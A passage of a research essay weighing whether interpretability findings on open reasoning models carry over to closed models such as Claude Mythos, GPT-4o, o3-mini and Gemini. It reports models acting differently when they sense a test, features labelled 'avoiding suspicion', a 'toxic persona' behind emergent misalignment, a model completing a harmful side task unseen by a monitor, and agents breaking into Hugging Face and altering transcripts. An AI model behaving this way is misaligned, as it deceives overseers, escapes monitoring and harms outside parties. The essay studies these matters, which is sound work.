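In another printed example, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well and kept pointing the user towards friends and a therapist. The conversation was a test, and the NLA texts described it as a "reward-model scoring example", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include mechanistic interpretability results. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became more active during post-training. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model along these features.

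Anthropic reports how common the signals are in Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share of transcripts scoring at least 6 at 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

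cheema objects that the card reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. A model that treats a conversation as a test might behave better than usual or, as in some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, comply with a request that it takes to be a test of refusal. Steering against the signal and rerunning the audit would help to measure the effect. Some of the rise could also come from the tools, if they read some models' activations better than others'.

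The studies of refusal in open reasoning models did not measure this signal. Outsiders could now look for it with Anthropic's method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs for popular open models.

### Watching features during reinforcement learning

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, with features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A pipeline sampled transcripts during training and used features like these to select the ones people should read. A feature can be useful as a filter even if its label is only roughly right, but a roughly right label is not enough to support a claim about what the model computes,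 as the dispute over reasoning features in open models showed.

In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov reports that Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview with emotions. Steering towards calm, positive emotions shortened the model's deliberation and led to more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects. The closest open-model result is from Cheng and colleagues, who found that subtracting a confidence direction makes Qwen3-32B backtrack more. In both cases, steering a property other than deliberation changed how much the model deliberated. But Cheng and colleagues worked with proposed answers, so their results include nothing comparable to the destructive actions.

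### OpenAI's persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied two closed OpenAI models, the chat model GPT-4o and the RL-trained reasoning model o3-mini. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini further with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. Training in many of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, and more so if it had started without safety training. Its chains of thought sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number, so it can't describe a malicious character in any detail. The researchers suggest that the training may draw on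 a representation the model already has.

They looked for that representation in GPT-4o, not in o3-mini. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle-layer activations on pretraining text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after supervised training on bad advice, took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen in the most relevant way, and steered with each. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour in the misaligned versions.

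The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the behavioural test showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

The evidence for the feature therefore comes from a chat model that had supervised training, while the reasoning model provides only the text it wrote. The characters in o3-mini's chains of thought make it plausible that it has a similar feature, but confirming this would require an SAE trained on o3-mini.

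Open models also show emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others, who produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, in one case by training a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. The closest open experiment with a reasoning model is *It's Just a Small Weapon*, which rewarded gpt-oss-20b for misbehaviour, but it too relied on the text of the model's reasoning.

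### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says that a Google team added probes to production deployments of Gemini. Reading activations is evidently practical on a closed model in everyday use, as it was on DeepSeek-R1 in the laboratory. But probes in a product are used for detection, and their use reveals little about how Gemini reasons.

The table sets the main closed-model findings beside the nearest open ones.

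| Closed model and finding | Nearest open-model result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1: decision to act precedes the reasoning about it | Early answers in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b | Similar, but actions against multiple-choice answers |
| Mythos 5.1: activations register a made-up result | Correctness probes on R1-Distill and QwQ-32B | Similar |
| Sonnet 4.5, Mythos 5.2: internal signs of being tested | Refusal studies did not measure them | Not tested in those studies |
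| Mythos Preview: emotions change deliberation and actions | Confidence changes backtracking in Qwen3-32B | Similar for deliberation, untested for actions |
| GPT-4o: "toxic persona" feature controls misalignment | Emergent misalignment in small open models | Same behaviour |
| o3-mini: rewards for wrong answers cause broad misalignment | gpt-oss-20b, rewarded for misbehaviour | Related training, different measures |
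| Gemini: probes in production | Probes on DeepSeek-R1 | Same method, different purpose |

None of these pairs is the same experiment run on both an open and a closed model. The studies of verification heads, sentence resampling, weight comparisons and reconstructions of the reasoning gain also seem to have no published counterparts for closed models.

### How far gpt-oss bridges the gap

gpt-oss is the best link between the two groups, because one company trained both it and o3, and says that it used similar reinforcement learning techniques. The larger model nearly matches OpenAI's closed o4-mini on core reasoning tests, and the smaller one is comparable to o3-mini, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025). Both also use tools, and their chat format has separate channels for the chain of thought, tool calls and the final answer. Researchers could therefore study tool use in an open model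 that resembles a closed one, although most of the experiments on gpt-oss so far have used self-contained questions.

OpenAI's model card gives the architecture and outlines the safety training, but not how much reinforcement learning the models had or whether they were first trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Without the base models, outsiders can't work this out from the weights. "Similar techniques" could mean nearly the same training on a smaller scale, or the same algorithm with different problems and rewards.

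Even so, where gpt-oss and the R1-Distill models differ, as in the timing of refusals, gpt-oss is probably the better guide to o3. It is weaker evidence about models further removed from o3, such as GPT-6 Astra, and no particular evidence about Claude or Gemini.

OpenAI could test whether findings from open models hold for its closed ones by running the same probe experiment on gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini. Outside researchers may also get the chance. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models on site. If Goodfire gets access to activations, it could train sparse autoencoders on an OpenAI reasoning model, as it did on DeepSeek-R1.

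### Reasons to expect similar mechanisms

Most of the researchers cited here wrote about particular models, not about inferring from open models to closed ones, but their results and warnings are relevant to such inferences.

The best argument for inferring from open models to closed ones is that training after pretraining seems to reuse what the model has already learned. Ward et al. and Venhoff et al. argue for this in open models. Wang et al. started from the same hypothesis in GPT-4o, so they trained their SAE on pretraining text. The features they found did control behaviour after later training. If reasoning also draws on pretrained representations, and companies pretrain on much the same web pages, open and closed models are likely to have related mechanisms.

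We don't know how much the pretraining data of closed and open models overlaps. Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as sources, but doesn't give their proportions. Gandhi and colleagues showed that differences in this data matter, since the same reinforcement learning helped Qwen far more than Llama until they changed Llama's training data.

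Some open models have also learned from text that closed models wrote, such as the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data. This is a good reason to expect similar wording but a weak reason to expect similar circuits, because a model can learn to write "Wait, let me check" without acquiring the mechanism that produced the phrase in the closed model.

### Reasons to expect differences

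Outsiders know too little about how closed models are trained to check the similarities. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists Claude Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Without such details, outsiders can't identify the open model that would make the fairest comparison, though the secrecy isn't evidence that closed models work differently.

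Closed models have probably had far more reinforcement learning than the open models in these studies. That could matter, since in Zhu and colleagues' comparison a run of more than 3,000 steps changed more of a model's weights than another run from the same starting point. Wang and colleagues warn that their method may depend on training being short. They compared GPT-4o before and after a brief, narrow stage of training that left most of its representations unchanged, and they expect longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

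Safety training may also differ. DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's chain of thought directly. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* mentions a practice of "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". If Anthropic followed that practice throughout, training pushed R1's written reasoning to look safe more directly than it did Claude's. A study of what R1 leaves out of its reasoning could then overstate how much Claude leaves out. Training may still have affected Claude's reasoning indirectly, because rewarding an answer can change the reasoning that leads to it.

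Much of the open-model evidence comes from mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, but companies increasingly use their models as agents that run tools for hours. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes its statement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Henry applies this to an incident in July 2026, when agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had altered, and could not query the main model. Their report and OpenAI's contain no analysis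 of activations. If insiders lack this evidence for a closed model, outsiders can't supply it by studying an open model that solves AIME problems.

The hardest problem with inferring from open models is their age. In an *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey expects that reading a model's text may catch fewer problems as more of the thinking happens internally. Mythos 5.1 had already shown signs of this. On a test where it had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, its success rate under its best prompt was almost the same whether extended reasoning was off, at low effort or at maximum effort.

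This affects some open-model findings more than others. Results about the role of individual sentences, such as those of Bogdan and colleagues, depend on the model needing its written steps, so they may describe newer closed models poorly. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 already needed its chain of thought less than the distilled models did. Results about what activations contain could apply better to newer closed models, because reasoning that isn't written out still has to take place in the activations.

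### What is likely to carry over

The more specific a finding is, the less likely it is to carry over to another model. The safest claim is that a method works. Steering with SAE features changed the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, which differ in developer, training and purpose, so it will probably have some effect in the next closed model too. Anthropic also used SAE features, together with attribution graphs, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The settings a method needs may not carry over. Goodfire could steer R1 only after the model had written its usual opening, and nothing suggests that the same is true of Claude.

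A claim that a kind of mechanism exists deserves moderate confidence. Take the finding that a model's answer can be readable in its activations well before the text states it. Two independent open families, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, show this on easy questions. A standard formula for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next case will agree after k successes in n trials:

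(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula gives 3/4 for two successes in two trials. It assumes no prior knowledge and treats a closed model as another random draw from the same population, an assumption that is doubtful because the model's training is undisclosed. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1 deciding before it reasoned raises the estimate only slightly, because it concerns actions and includes no counts.

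There is no reason to expect specific numbers and layers to carry over from one model to another. To control backtracking, Venhoff and colleagues steered one distilled model a little over a third of the way through its layers and another 60% of the way through, even though both had learned from the same examples. Companies face the same difficulty with their own tools. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe built for one target model and leaves open whether its results transfer to other deployed systems.
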